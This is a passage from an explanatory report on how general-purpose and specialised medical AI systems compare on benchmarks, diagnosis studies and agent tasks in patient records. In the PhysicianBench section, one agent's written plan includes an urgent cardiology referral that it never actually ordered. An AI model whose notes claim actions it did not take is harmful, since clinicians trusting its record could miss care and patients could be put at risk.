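TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports that the researchers suggested hospitals build models on their own data and use general-purpose models for less sensitive tasks.

### Objections and a contrary result

The first version of the study used only MedQA and HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the sole grader on HealthBench. One peer reviewer objected that OpenAI had made the benchmark, the grader and one of the leading models. Both sets of questions were also public, so they might have been in the general models' training data. Vishwanath and colleagues responded by adding the clinicians' questions, which had never been public, and by replacing the single grader with a panel of the same three general models they were testing. The reviewer considered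 the panel an improvement but wanted the physicians' ratings to be the primary evidence, which is the right way to read the study.

Those ratings have weaknesses too. Physicians often disagreed about the same answer. Their scores were within one point of each other 89–95% of the time, but that isn't a demanding standard on a four-point scale. All 12 physicians still ranked the general models above the clinical products. The researchers typed questions into the clinical products through a browser because neither offered an API. They used OpenEvidence in September 2025 and February 2026 but the general models only in February, so some of OpenEvidence's answers may have come from an older version.

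OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that the company alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product and had been refused. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, replied that they stood by the results and had disclosed their interests as the rules required. UpToDate objected to the small sample, which others could not reproduce, and to the lack of a rigorous standard for correct answers.

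OpenEvidence also attacked the benchmarks. According to Kucharski, in *Benchmark bickering*, it cited a HealthBench answer that lost 20% for omitting a particular email header, which is a fair complaint about a test of medical ability. But Kucharski points out that the company had advertised a perfect score on the licensing exam in 2025, and three months after criticising the study's use of MedQA, it announced Darwin's perfect score on the same benchmark.

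Later in June, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) reported the opposite result in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. Working in their own specialties, 149 physicians compared pairs of anonymous answers to 620 questions that physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence. The general models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. OpenEvidence's share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 25 percentage points on accuracy and by 39 on the quality of its sources. None of the researchers worked for OpenEvidence, but the company supplied the questions, ran the surveys and paid the physicians.

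In each study, the real questions came from users of the kind of system that won. Clinicians learn what their usual tool answers well and may phrase their questions to suit it, which could have helped GPT in one study and OpenEvidence in the other. This cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenEvidence also led on 187 HealthBench questions in Feng and colleagues' study, though by less. In that study, physicians chose between two answers, whereas in the earlier one, AI graders checked each answer against a list of criteria. The grading method could therefore reverse the ranking even on the same benchmark, although OpenEvidence may also have improved between the tests.

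Zhao and colleagues' November 2026 results favour specialised systems, with caveats. Baichuan-M4, a Chinese model developed for medicine, ranked first overall and OpenEvidence second. OpenEvidence led on the laboratory reports but came seventh of ten on shorter cases that stated the question and supplied the necessary facts. The scoring also gave points for naming a supporting source, which OpenEvidence is likely to do without being asked because it was built to cite medical literature.

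Together, the comparisons suggest that neither kind of system is better overall. Adam Rodman, who took no part in Vishwanath and colleagues' study, is a physician who directs AI programmes at a Boston research centre. He told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence and takes difficult cases to a general model.

### Measuring breadth

HealthBench covers far more kinds of work than a licensing exam. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* describes 5,000 realistic scenarios across 26 specialties and 49 languages, with about 48,000 scoring criteria. A model might gain points for telling a patient to seek urgent care and lose them for giving a dangerous dose. GPT-4.1 scores the responses, and OpenAI found that it agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with one another. OpenAI reports that scores on the full benchmark rose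 from 32.0% for GPT-4o to 67.2% for the reasoning version of GPT-5.

HealthBench Professional contains 525 tasks for clinicians, covering consultations, documentation and medical research. In about a third of the examples, doctors were deliberately looking for the models' weaknesses, and the designers over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 by itself and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version with medical search and other tools. The physicians scored lower because their answers met fewer of the criteria, some of which a busy doctor might reasonably leave out, so 43.7 does not mean that they were wrong more than half the time.

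More recent general models have reached similar scores without the clinical version. Vellum, an AI software company, lists 63.4 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 60.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 56.6 for Fable 5.1. These scores are adjusted for length because longer answers have more chances to satisfy the criteria. On Artificial Analysis' *Healthcare & Medical Index*, which uses a different set of medical tasks, Fable 5.1 scores higher than GPT-6 Astra, 58 to 52. Comparing the breadth of two models therefore requires knowing which tasks an index includes and how much each one counts.

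MedHELM, a benchmark suite from Stanford, first sorts medical tasks into 121 types under five headings: clinical decisions, notes, communication with patients, research and administration. It then matches existing and new tests to these types, so any types without tests are easy to see. In the first results, from 2025, models did better at writing notes and communicating with patients than at administrative work. OpenAI has since cited MedHELM as an outside test on which its models rank at the top, but a model can rank high overall and still do poorly under one heading.

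### Where breadth is uneven

The gap between what general models know and what they can do has been largest in reading radiology images. In September 2025, Datta and colleagues published Radiology's Last Exam, a set of 50 difficult cases. Board-certified radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly and trainees 45%. GPT-5, the best of the general models, got 30% despite its excellent scores on written medical questions. By the end of the year, Gemini 3 Pro had reached 51% on the same cases, overtaking the trainees. Models have advanced considerably since then, so 51% is better read as a minimum than as an estimate of what they can do in December 2026.

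The lag is probably due partly to training data, since textbooks and journal articles are available in enormous numbers while most scans remain in hospital archives. A full CT examination can also contain hundreds of images, and part of a radiologist's job is to find the one that matters. A benchmark that presents a single selected image does not test this skill.

Results can also be uneven within text. On Zhao and colleagues' laboratory-report benchmark, the ten models earned 77% of the points for identifying relevant information but only 16% for recommending what to do next. All ten scored 67–86% on acute pancreatitis, but their scores on kidney disease ranged from 12% to 77%. Some of the lost points reflect the benchmark's reliance on Chinese guidelines, and no doctors took the test for comparison. Long records are also difficult for models. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest pass rate,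 43.9%, on Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, which requires models to combine information from many fragmented medical documents.

### The expected order of progress

In 2024, specialised systems still outperformed general models on a task that depended on finding or producing evidence. *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (2024) found that general models gave relevant, evidence-based answers to only 2–10% of clinical questions, compared with 24% for OpenEvidence and 58% for ChatRWD, an agent that runs new comparative studies on patient data. These results seemed to fit the natural expectation that narrow tools would lead to a medical generalist, and then to a general system.

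However, a medical generalist can arrive after a broader model and outperform it on medical work. Developers often make a medical product by starting with a general model and adding medical training, a search system or clinical tools. OpenAI built ChatGPT for Clinicians this way, and the additions raised its score on HealthBench Professional by about 11 points, more than the difference between the general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the same comparison.

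Narrow tools, chatbots and AI agents have developed partly side by side, and narrow tools were not the first step toward the other two. Queen of Hearts learned to detect heart attacks from ECG tracings, while the models behind today's chatbots learned mostly from text. A better ECG reader does not improve a chatbot unless someone connects the two, as the developers of an AI agent might. A hospital may use all three kinds of system at once.

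## Questioning patients and reaching a diagnosis

Exam questions and written cases supply facts that a doctor normally has to collect. A consultation starts with a brief complaint, and the doctor decides what to ask, which tests to order and when to stop looking. Researchers at Microsoft, Google and several hospitals have tested AI on parts of this process. In the best-known studies, the models outscored the doctors, but the size of the lead depended heavily on which cases the researchers chose and what help they allowed the doctors.

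### Why a finished summary is easier

Suppose the woman with chest pain has a tear in the wall of her aorta, the body's main artery, rather than a heart attack. A summary of her case might mention that her blood pressure was 150 in the right arm and 110 in the left, a clue that anyone who has studied the condition will recognise. In the emergency department, somebody has to think of measuring both arms, and a doctor who has already settled on a heart attack may not. Whoever wrote the summary knew the diagnosis, so they kept the second measurement and left out dozens of findings that led nowhere.

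Most tests of language models have used finished cases like these. *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic Multimodal Clinical Decision Making* (2026), by specialists in operations management, criticises earlier research for setting single, static tasks, such as one diagnosis from one vignette, when real decisions unfold over time. A static test can also hide a model's tendency to stop at the first plausible diagnosis or order too many scans, because the test supplies the results from the start.

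### Microsoft's sequential test

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, built a test in which the player has to ask for the facts. They started from 304 case reports in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. These come from its clinicopathological conferences (CPCs), where an expert reasons through a difficult case before learning the diagnosis. The resulting benchmark, SDBench, has the same rules for a doctor as for an AI system:

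1. The player reads an opening of two or three sentences. One case begins with a 29-year-old woman who has a sore throat, with swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, and has not improved on antibiotics.
2. At each turn the player asks questions about the patient's history or examination, orders specific tests, or commits to a diagnosis.
3. A "gatekeeper", which is a language model holding the full case file, reveals only what the player asked for.
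4. A separate program adds up the price of the visits and tests.
5. Once the player commits, a "judge", also a language model, compares the answer with the published diagnosis. The player cannot try again.

The gatekeeper refuses vague requests such as "blood work" but provides results for specific tests such as a complete blood count. In early trials it replied "not available" whenever the published case lacked a result, and players could infer from this that they were on the wrong track. Nori and colleagues therefore had it invent a result that fitted the rest of the case. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies flagged eight as possible problems and agreed that none had given away the diagnosis. Because the model has access to the diagnosis when it invents results, they may still fit the disease more neatly than a real patient's results would.

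The judge scores each answer from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct. A 4 means the player named the right disease but missed a detail that would hardly change the treatment. When Microsoft's own physicians graded 112 of the answers, they disagreed with the judge on five, and in four of those the judge had been too strict.

Each visit costs $300, covers any number of consecutive questions, and ends when the player orders a test. Test prices come from a list that a large US health system published in 2023. Nori and colleagues use money partly as a stand-in for other burdens, since expensive tests are often also invasive or slow. The stand-in is rough because a cheap test can still hurt, and the total cost does not reflect how long a very ill patient waited for the result.

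### One case, three ways through it

In an invented case, a 45-year-old man has had fever, night sweats and back pain for five weeks. He has brucellosis, a bacterial infection that people can catch from unpasteurised milk. He drinks goat's milk from a cousin's farm, but the opening of the case does not mention this. Suppose a visit costs $300, a blood count $30, an antibody test for brucellosis $90, a CT scan $1,400 and an MRI of the spine $1,900.

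System A asks about travel, animals and food before ordering any tests. It learns about the milk, then orders the blood count and the antibody test, which comes back positive. System B asks only about the pain, then orders the blood count and both scans. The MRI shows an infection in the spine, and B diagnoses tuberculosis, which can look much the same on a scan as the patient's actual disease but needs different drugs. System C begins as B did, but before giving a diagnosis it goes back to ask about food, which starts a second visit, and then orders the antibody test.

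| System | Visits | Tests | Answer | Judge's score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $300 | $120 | Brucellosis | 5 (correct) | $420 |
| B | $300 | $3,330 | Tuberculosis of the spine | 2 (wrong) | $3,630 |
| C | $600 | $3,420 | Brucellosis | 5 (correct) | $4,020 |

SDBench averages accuracy and cost separately over its hundreds of cases and plots one against the other. A is better than C because it is just as accurate for about a tenth of the money. Ranking by cost alone would put B above C, even though B's patient goes home with the wrong drugs. On these averages, a system is on the Pareto frontier if no other system is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Choosing between two systems on the frontier means deciding how much an extra correct diagnosis is worth.

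### Five doctors played by one model

Nori and colleagues also built a system to take their test, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). It uses instructions and software to make an existing general-purpose model play a panel of five doctors. "Dr. Hypothesis" keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses. "Dr. Test-Chooser" picks up to three tests a round that would best tell them apart. "Dr. Challenger" looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, "Dr. Stewardship" objects to costly tests when a cheaper one would do, and "Dr. Checklist" checks that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent. After a debate, the panel asks questions, orders tests or, if it is confident enough, gives a diagnosis.

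Dr. Hypothesis is supposed to update its probabilities by Bayes' rule. If the panel rates disease X as twice as likely as disease Y, and the patient turns out to have a symptom four times as common in Y as in X, the panel should then rate Y as twice as likely as X. Researchers built diagnostic programs on this principle decades ago for kidney disease, trauma and other conditions, but experts had to supply the probabilities linking every finding to every disease. A language model can estimate these probabilities from its training data, but the estimates may be wrong.

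One case shows what the panel adds. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain MRI and other tests, and reached a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. From the first round, the panel considered poisons available in a hospital, and it asked the patient about hand sanitiser. The patient admitted drinking it, and a blood test supported the diagnosis, at a total cost of $795.

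*顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), on the Chinese technology site DoNews, retells the second case, which comes from the later *Science* paper on MAI-DxO. A patient had suffered months of falls, weak legs, bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. Without the panel, GPT-5 investigated nerve disease. The panel linked the gum and tooth problems to an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit, tested for vitamin C and found scurvy.

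In both cases the plain model stayed with its first idea. According to M3 Global Research, a healthcare research company, a 2026 study in *JAMA Network Open* by Rao and colleagues found the same weakness in language models, which tend to settle on a diagnosis too early when several remain possible. They concluded that such models were not ready to make clinical decisions by themselves. The panel shows that better instructions can partly correct this fault without retraining.

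### The 2025 result

Microsoft announced the first results in June 2025. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, reported that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed up to 85% of the cases, more than four times the rate of experienced physicians.

| Player | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
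| MAI-DxO with o3, cheaper setting | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

With o3, the panel saved a lot of money but added little accuracy. It improved weaker models' accuracy more. Among models working alone, those that ordered few tests got 30–50% of the cases right, while those that spent $4,000–7,900 got 70–79%. The weaker models spent less mainly because their possible diagnoses left out the diseases that the missing tests would have found.

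The doctors worked under conditions that made low scores likely. Seventeen were primary care physicians and four were hospital generalists, while the cases covered every specialty. Nori and colleagues barred them from using search engines, language models or any other online source, partly because the published answers were online. The doctors had no time limit but were told to finish as many cases as possible, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. The best still scored 41%, twice the group's average.

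The doctors also attempted only the 56 most recent cases, whereas the AI scores cover all 304. This difference does not explain the gap, because the AI systems tended to do slightly better on the 56. Memorization of the published cases does not explain it either, since most of the 56 appeared after the models' training data ended.

CPC-Bench, which Buckley and colleagues built in 2025 from 7,102 of the journal's conferences, presents each case all at once. On 377 recent cases, o3 ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% and among its top ten in 84%. It did better on SDBench, where it had to collect the facts itself. The two benchmarks score answers differently, but another reason is that a conference presentation usually stops just short of the decisive test, which a player can order on SDBench. A finished summary is therefore easier to diagnose than an unfolding case only if it includes the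 most important findings. On CPC-Bench, o3 was weaker at interpreting images, answering only 67% of the journal's image questions correctly.

### A fairer comparison

Microsoft published a revised study in *Science* on October 22, 2026. It let some doctors consult textbooks and online references, and it added a set of more typical emergency department cases. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) contrasts the AI tool's stepwise method with the all-at-once approach of most medical AI. The 2026 scores below are from EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

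| Cases and conditions | MAI-DxO | Doctors | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cases, no references (2025) | 80% | 20% | 60 |
| Hard cases, no references (2026) | 83% | 22% | 61 |
| Hard cases, with references (2026) | 83% | 36% | 47 |
| Emergency cases (2026) | 80% | 47% | 33 |

Access to references raised the doctors' score by 14 points and cut the AI's lead on the hard cases by almost a quarter. On the emergency cases, the lead was barely half its original size. In 2025 the AI was reported to be four times as accurate as the doctors, but this fell to 2.3 times when the doctors had references and 1.7 times on more ordinary patients. The differences remained large even under fairer testing.

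The comparison still favors the AI because specialists or teams of doctors usually handle cases this difficult, and the study included neither. Nori and colleagues had already asked whether such a system should be compared with one physician or a whole hospital team. The answer depends on which doctors the patient can see. A patient in a large city hospital would see specialists, so the system would have to outperform them to be worth using. A patient several hours from the nearest specialist may have only a generalist, and for that patient the published comparison is about right.

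Microsoft's panel contributed less to the results than headlines suggested. Sizov (2026), in the Ukrainian news report *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, gives the scores of the underlying models. GPT-5 alone diagnosed 78.9% of the hard cases at about $8,400 each. The panel added roughly four points and saved about $3,000 a case. Sizov describes these dollar figures as the cost of running the AI, but they are the benchmark's prices for the patient's visits and tests. Running the model cost Nori and colleagues about 15 cents a case. With GPT-5.5, a model from April 2026, the panel raised the score from 72% to almost 87%. The newer model alone had done worse than GPT-5, so a stronger general model does not always ask better questions without instructions to do so.

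The panel made almost no difference on the emergency cases. GPT-5.5 scored about 85% both with and without it, at similar cost. The first plausible diagnosis is probably right more often in an ordinary emergency department than in a famous medical puzzle, so a devil's advocate has less to correct.

### Rare diseases and ordinary patients

Medical students learn to consider common illnesses before rare ones. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* raised the concern that the system behind the 2025 result may be good at diagnosing rare illnesses but not common ones. The journal's cases include some common illnesses, such as pneumonia from Covid-19, but its editors choose cases that teach something. In one case, a newborn's low blood sugar came from a tumour. A doctor who suspected a tumour in every baby with low blood sugar would do far more harm than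 good.

The more serious problem is that none of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false positives, the patients whom the system would wrongly label as ill. Suppose 10 of 10,000 patients at a clinic have a rare disease, and a system flags 90% of those who have it and 2% of those who do not. It finds nine of the ten, but it also sends about 200 other people for tests they do not need, some of them invasive. A benchmark made up only of sick people would credit the system with the nine cases without counting the 200 false positives.

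Despite this objection, the hard cases are still worth testing. Patients with rare diseases can wait years for a diagnosis, and a system that shortens the wait is useful even if it is never used for minor illnesses such as sore throats. But a score on such cases doesn't measure accuracy in general practice. The emergency cases are a better guide, although the share of correct diagnoses doesn't show how many false alarms a system would raise among people with nothing much wrong.

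### Seventy-six emergency patients

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues tested o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024, on the records of real emergency patients. They also gave it the journal's hard cases as complete vignettes and asked it to suggest the next test. The study, which is separate from Brodeur's work on AMIE, appeared in *Science* on April 30, 2026. According to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), o1 consistently outperformed physicians across these tasks.

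The emergency part of the study used 76 patients. At triage, when staff have recorded only the first few facts, o1 gave a correct or very close diagnosis for 51 patients (67.1%). The two physicians who worked from the same records did so for 42 (55.3%) and 38 (50.0%). The model's nine-patient lead over the better physician is encouraging, but chance could account for part of it in so small a group. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) notes that the early stage matters because a fever at triage could be seasonal flu or life-threatening sepsis.

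These were unselected-looking, messy cases rather than published puzzles, which answers some of the complaint about zebras.

They did not test questioning, however, because neither the model nor the doctors could ask the patient anything, and a nurse had already decided what to write down.

The records were also text only. A doctor at the bedside would notice grey skin, laboured breathing or a hand pressed to the belly, and could look at the scans directly. The physicians in the study also lacked this information, so their 55.3% probably understates how well they would do in person. The model's score is at least as likely to understate what AI can do, because o1 was already an old model when the study appeared. The summary by epocrates recommends using such models for second opinions, especially early in care, until trials that follow patients forward in time confirm the result.

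Microsoft plans a study of that kind with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Sizov says patients will receive their normal care, and those who consent will also talk to MAI-DxO. Researchers will then compare its recommendations with the doctors'. Microsoft has not given a start date, according to EconoTimes.

### Consultations by text chat

SDBench's gatekeeper is easier to question than most patients because it replies in clinical language, never forgets a symptom and never misunderstands a question. Tu and colleagues tested Google's AMIE in something closer to a conversation, using 159 scenarios with actors as patients. Its diagnoses were more accurate than those of 20 primary care physicians. Specialist physicians who reviewed the consultations also rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors preferred it on 25 of 26, including measures of empathy.

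Tu and colleagues then tested where AMIE's advantage came from by having it make diagnoses from transcripts of the doctors' consultations. It did about as well as it had from its own conversations, and better than the doctors who had asked the questions. AMIE was therefore roughly equal to the doctors at collecting information and better at interpreting it. This is a more modest result than the overall scores suggest for a system designed to question patients, but it also means that a doctor could ask the questions and let the AI suggest a diagnosis.

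The unfamiliar text format probably handicapped the doctors, who normally hear and see their patients. A language model produces a long, courteous reply in seconds, while a doctor typing against the clock writes a short one, which an actor may take for indifference. Typing speed could therefore explain some of the difference in empathy scores. SDBench has a similar weakness, since its doctors also worked through a chat window. The format is fair, though, for judging a service that patients would use by text, and many people already describe their symptoms to chatbots.

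In 2025 Saab and colleagues at Google tested a version of AMIE that also accepts images and documents. In 105 scenarios, actors could upload photographs of skin, ECG tracings and medical documents during the chat. The system tracks what information about the patient is still missing and uses this to choose its next question or to request an image. Specialists rated it above primary care physicians on 29 of 32 general measures and on seven of nine measures of image and document handling. In separate studies, Google tested AMIE over several visits with actors and with real patients.

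This version could ask the woman with chest pain for her ECG, which the earlier version could not read, but someone else would still have to record it. The scenarios supplied suitable images in advance, so AMIE did not have to guide a frightened patient through taking a usable photograph of a rash, or notice a rash the patient had not mentioned.

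## Managing illness over time and working in patient records

Treatment can continue for years after a diagnosis, as doctors choose drugs, see how the patient responds and change the plan. They do much of this through an electronic record, where a decision usually has no effect until somebody enters it as an order. General-purpose models now write good treatment plans for simulated patients and carry out short instructions in a test record with few errors. They do much worse on long tasks that combine treatment planning with work in the record.

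### After the diagnosis

Suppose the woman with chest pain comes back six months after her heart attack, breathless on the stairs. She takes two drugs to prevent clots, and one of them, ticagrelor, can cause breathlessness. Her doctor needs to know when the breathlessness began, when she started ticagrelor and how well her heart was pumping when she left hospital. These facts come from different parts of her record.

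Guidelines usually recommend two anti-clotting drugs for about a year after a heart attack, so the doctor can't stop one without replacing it. Clopidogrel is a common substitute, but the patient also takes omeprazole for heartburn, which can weaken clopidogrel's effect, so the doctor changes the heartburn medicine too. The doctor must cancel both old prescriptions as well as write the new ones, because if the ticagrelor order stays active, the patient may take three anti-clotting drugs at once and bleed.

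Managing illness over time is harder to score than diagnosis. Several plans may be acceptable, and a plan that was right in March may be wrong in September because a kidney test result has changed.

### Plans over several visits

In a 2026 *Nature* study, Liévin and colleagues at Google compared AMIE with 21 doctors on follow-up care, using 100 scenarios in which a simulated patient returned for further visits. Reviewers judged AMIE's first-visit plans appropriate in 95% of cases and the doctors' in 72%. This 23-point lead is almost twice AMIE's lead in diagnosis in the earlier one-visit study. However, a first visit involves no earlier plan to remember or revise, so the figure mainly measures how well AMIE chooses an initial treatment. Because the patients were simulated, no one took the drugs, and an appropriate plan can still fail if a patient cannot afford or tolerate them.

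In *ResidencyRL*, a later Google paper, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) tested whether practice improves such care. They trained Gemini 3.5 Flash on simulated consultations drawn from 57,000 generated cases, with another model playing the patient. Some of these patients are deliberately unhelpful. One has swollen lips and says only that she takes "a blood pressure pill", and will not name it unless the agent asks directly. ACE inhibitors, a common type of blood pressure drug, can cause this swelling, so an agent that does not ask may treat her for an allergy and leave her on the drug.

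The researchers then tested the agent on a multi-visit benchmark with 120 scenarios and 360 visits, which also measures how well it uses guidelines and remembers information between visits. Training raised the score for management reasoning from 80.1% to 88.4%, although the agent had not trained on multi-visit care. Much of the skill needed for follow-up therefore seems to carry over from single consultations, at least in simulation. The test compared the agent only with the untrained model, so it doesn't show how well the agent would do against doctors at later visits.

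### One drug, adjusted every day

A much simpler program has already managed a treatment in real patients. Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*, randomised 32 adults with type 2 diabetes to two groups for eight weeks. Half spoke to an Amazon smart speaker for about two minutes a day. They reported their morning blood sugar and recent insulin use, and the speaker told them what dose to take. For the other half, their usual clinicians adjusted the insulin.

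Patients with the speaker took a median of 15 days to reach the best dose. In the other group, fewer than half reached it within the 56 days of the trial. By the end, 13 of the 16 patients with the speaker had their blood sugar under control, compared with 4 of the 16 in the other group. No patient in either group had a severe episode of low blood sugar.

The voice assistant is a narrow tool. The AI handled the conversation, but the program followed fixed rules based on published guidelines, and a clinician chose each patient's starting dose, target and adjustment rules. The program could not detect that a patient's kidneys were failing. Its advantage probably came from changing doses more often, an average of 7.3 times per patient compared with 1.6 for the clinicians.

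More sophisticated dosing does not necessarily help. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomised trials, describes a tool that adapted insulin doses to each person with type 1 diabetes. Among 33 participants, it controlled blood sugar no better than an ordinary dose calculator, and participants accepted 79% of its mealtime suggestions, compared with 94% of the calculator's. Both trials are small, but they suggest that frequent adjustments that patients follow can matter more than a more sophisticated choice of dose.

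### How an agent works in a record

The voice assistant needed only a few numbers from each patient, but full records can be much larger. In one set of 100 hospital patients that researchers use to test agents, the records average nearly 8,000 entries each. An agent cannot take in that much at once, so it has to request the entries it needs. Many record systems support a common standard for such requests, FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources).

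Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2026), in *PhysicianBench*, gave agents 14 tools, most of them for searching a FHIR record or adding to it. One of their tasks concerns a 69-year-old woman whose adrenal glands make too little cortisol, a hormone that helps the body cope with stress. She takes hydrocortisone to replace it, but has written to say that she is tired, with unstable blood pressure and a fast heartbeat. The agent should work through five stages:

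1. **Query:** It requests her diagnoses, medicines, laboratory results and vital signs.
2. **Read:** It finds that she takes 15 mg of hydrocortisone a day, the bottom of the usual range. It also has to establish that her condition is secondary, meaning that the fault lies in the signals to her adrenal glands rather than in the glands themselves.
3. **Decide:** It recognises that the dose may be too low and proposes a specific increase.
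4. **Order:** It creates a cardiology referral for her blood pressure, with the correct patient and code.
5. **Document:** It writes a plan that includes what to do if she does not improve.

Claude Opus 4.6 retrieved the relevant data but misinterpreted a high level of one hormone as a sign that the adrenal glands themselves had failed. It recommended fludrocortisone, a drug the patient did not need and that could raise her blood pressure further. Its plan also included an urgent cardiology referral, but it never created the order. A doctor who read only the plan could easily assume the referral had been ordered.

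MIRA, the agent that diagnosed replayed hospital cases more accurately than physicians, works through similar stages. Ferber and colleagues ran it on 574 emergency cases in all. Each case covers a single visit, so their *Nature* study is better evidence about ordering and prescribing in a patient record than about managing an illness over months.

### Short instructions

*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested more basic skills with 300 tasks written by two doctors. In a typical task, the agent must check a patient's latest potassium level and, if it is low, order a replacement dose using a given formula. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 69.7% of the tasks. Some of the models' failures were trivial, such as answering with a full sentence when the test required only a number.

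Models have since nearly solved this benchmark. *Cura 1T* (2026) reports 94.0% for the healthcare model of that name and 93.7% for the best of the leading models it was compared with. Before extra training, Cura's main problem was entering orders. It often chose the right action but left out a required field or used the wrong code, so the record system rejected the entry. *Medmarks* (2026) reports that adding memory raised GPT-4.1's score from 91.0% to 98.0%. But that memory came from tasks the model had previously failed, and the benchmark has only ten kinds of task, so part of the gain may come from practice for this particular test.

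### Long tasks

PhysicianBench is much harder. Its 100 tasks come from real cases in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist for advice, and they take an average of 27 tool calls. Liu and colleagues divided the tasks into 670 checkpoints, such as finding a test result or placing a referral. An agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint. GPT-5.5, the best of 12 models, succeeded in 46.3% of attempts and completed 28% of tasks in all three attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 came second, succeeding in 31.7% of attempts.

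These scores don't show how far the models are from doctors, because no doctors took the test. The scoring is also strict, so a doctor who adjusted the adrenal patient's hydrocortisone correctly but did not write down a contingency plan would fail the task.

*MedUIGym* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) tested newer models on both benchmarks. The agents read screenshots and used a mouse and keyboard, as hospital staff do, instead of sending requests directly to the record system.

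| Benchmark | Model | How it used the record | Tasks tested | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Direct requests | 300 | 69.7% |
| MedAgentBench | Cura 1T | Direct requests | 300 | 94.0% |
| MedAgentBench | GPT-6.1 Terra | Screen | 30 | 100% |
| PhysicianBench | GPT-5.5 | Direct requests | 100 | 46.3% |
| PhysicianBench | GPT-6.1 Terra | Screen | 10 | 10% |

The last row does not show that newer models are worse. GPT-6.1 Terra completed one task out of ten, which a model with a true success rate of 40% could occasionally do by bad luck. Using the screen is also harder than making direct requests. When Qiao and colleagues switched another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, from direct requests to the screen, its average score on tasks from outside its training sources fell from 69.3 to 43.5. In one case, it reported a patient's breathing rate as 18 breaths a minute, the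 upper limit of the normal range printed on the chart, when the actual rate was 30.

*InclusionMed* (2026) is a better guide to how current models handle direct requests. Ten leading models together failed 912 PhysicianBench checkpoints, about 14% of the total. If the failures were spread evenly, the models would complete roughly 38% of tasks on average. The true average is probably higher, because failures tend to cluster in the hardest tasks, leaving more of the others free of errors.

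Clinical reasoning accounted for about half of the failed checkpoints in both studies. In a closer look at GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, Liu and colleagues found that outright wrong conclusions were rare. More often, the model reached roughly the right answer but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. When models failed to act, they most often wrote the right action in the note but placed no order in the record, as with the missing cardiology referral.

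Reasoning accounted for a large share of the failures partly because it was the most frequently tested skill. *InclusionMed* found that the models' failure rate was highest on checkpoints that tested carrying out actions, with a median of 17.4%. A hospital could catch many of these failures with a program that compares the note with the orders. A missing safety warning is harder to detect because the checker has to know that the warning was needed.

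### The arithmetic of long tasks

Small error rates compound over many steps. Suppose a task takes 27 steps, each step independently succeeds 98% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of completing the task is 0.98^27, or about 58%.

| Reliability per step | 3-step task | 27-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 25% |
| 98% | 94% | 58% |
| 99.5% | 99% | 87% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 97% |

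On a short benchmark, an agent that is 98% reliable per step would therefore look almost ready for use, but it would still fail 42% of long tasks. A seemingly minor improvement to 99.5% would cut those failures to 13%. This helps explain how models can nearly master MedAgentBench while struggling with PhysicianBench.

The number of steps is only part of the explanation, though. In the original MedAgentBench results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 82% of two-step tasks, which implies about 90% reliability per step. At that rate it should have completed about 74% of three-step tasks, but it completed only 23% of tasks with three or more steps. The longer tasks probably contained harder steps as well as more of them. Gemini 1.5 Pro did better on these tasks than on the two-step ones, 63% against 46%.

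GPT-5.5's repeated attempts at PhysicianBench also show that its errors are not purely random. If it had the same 46% chance of success on every task, it would succeed three times in a row on about 10% of them. The actual figure was 28%, so some tasks must be consistently easier for it than others. Trying again may correct a slip, but it helps less when the model makes the same error about the case each time.

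### Checking and recovery

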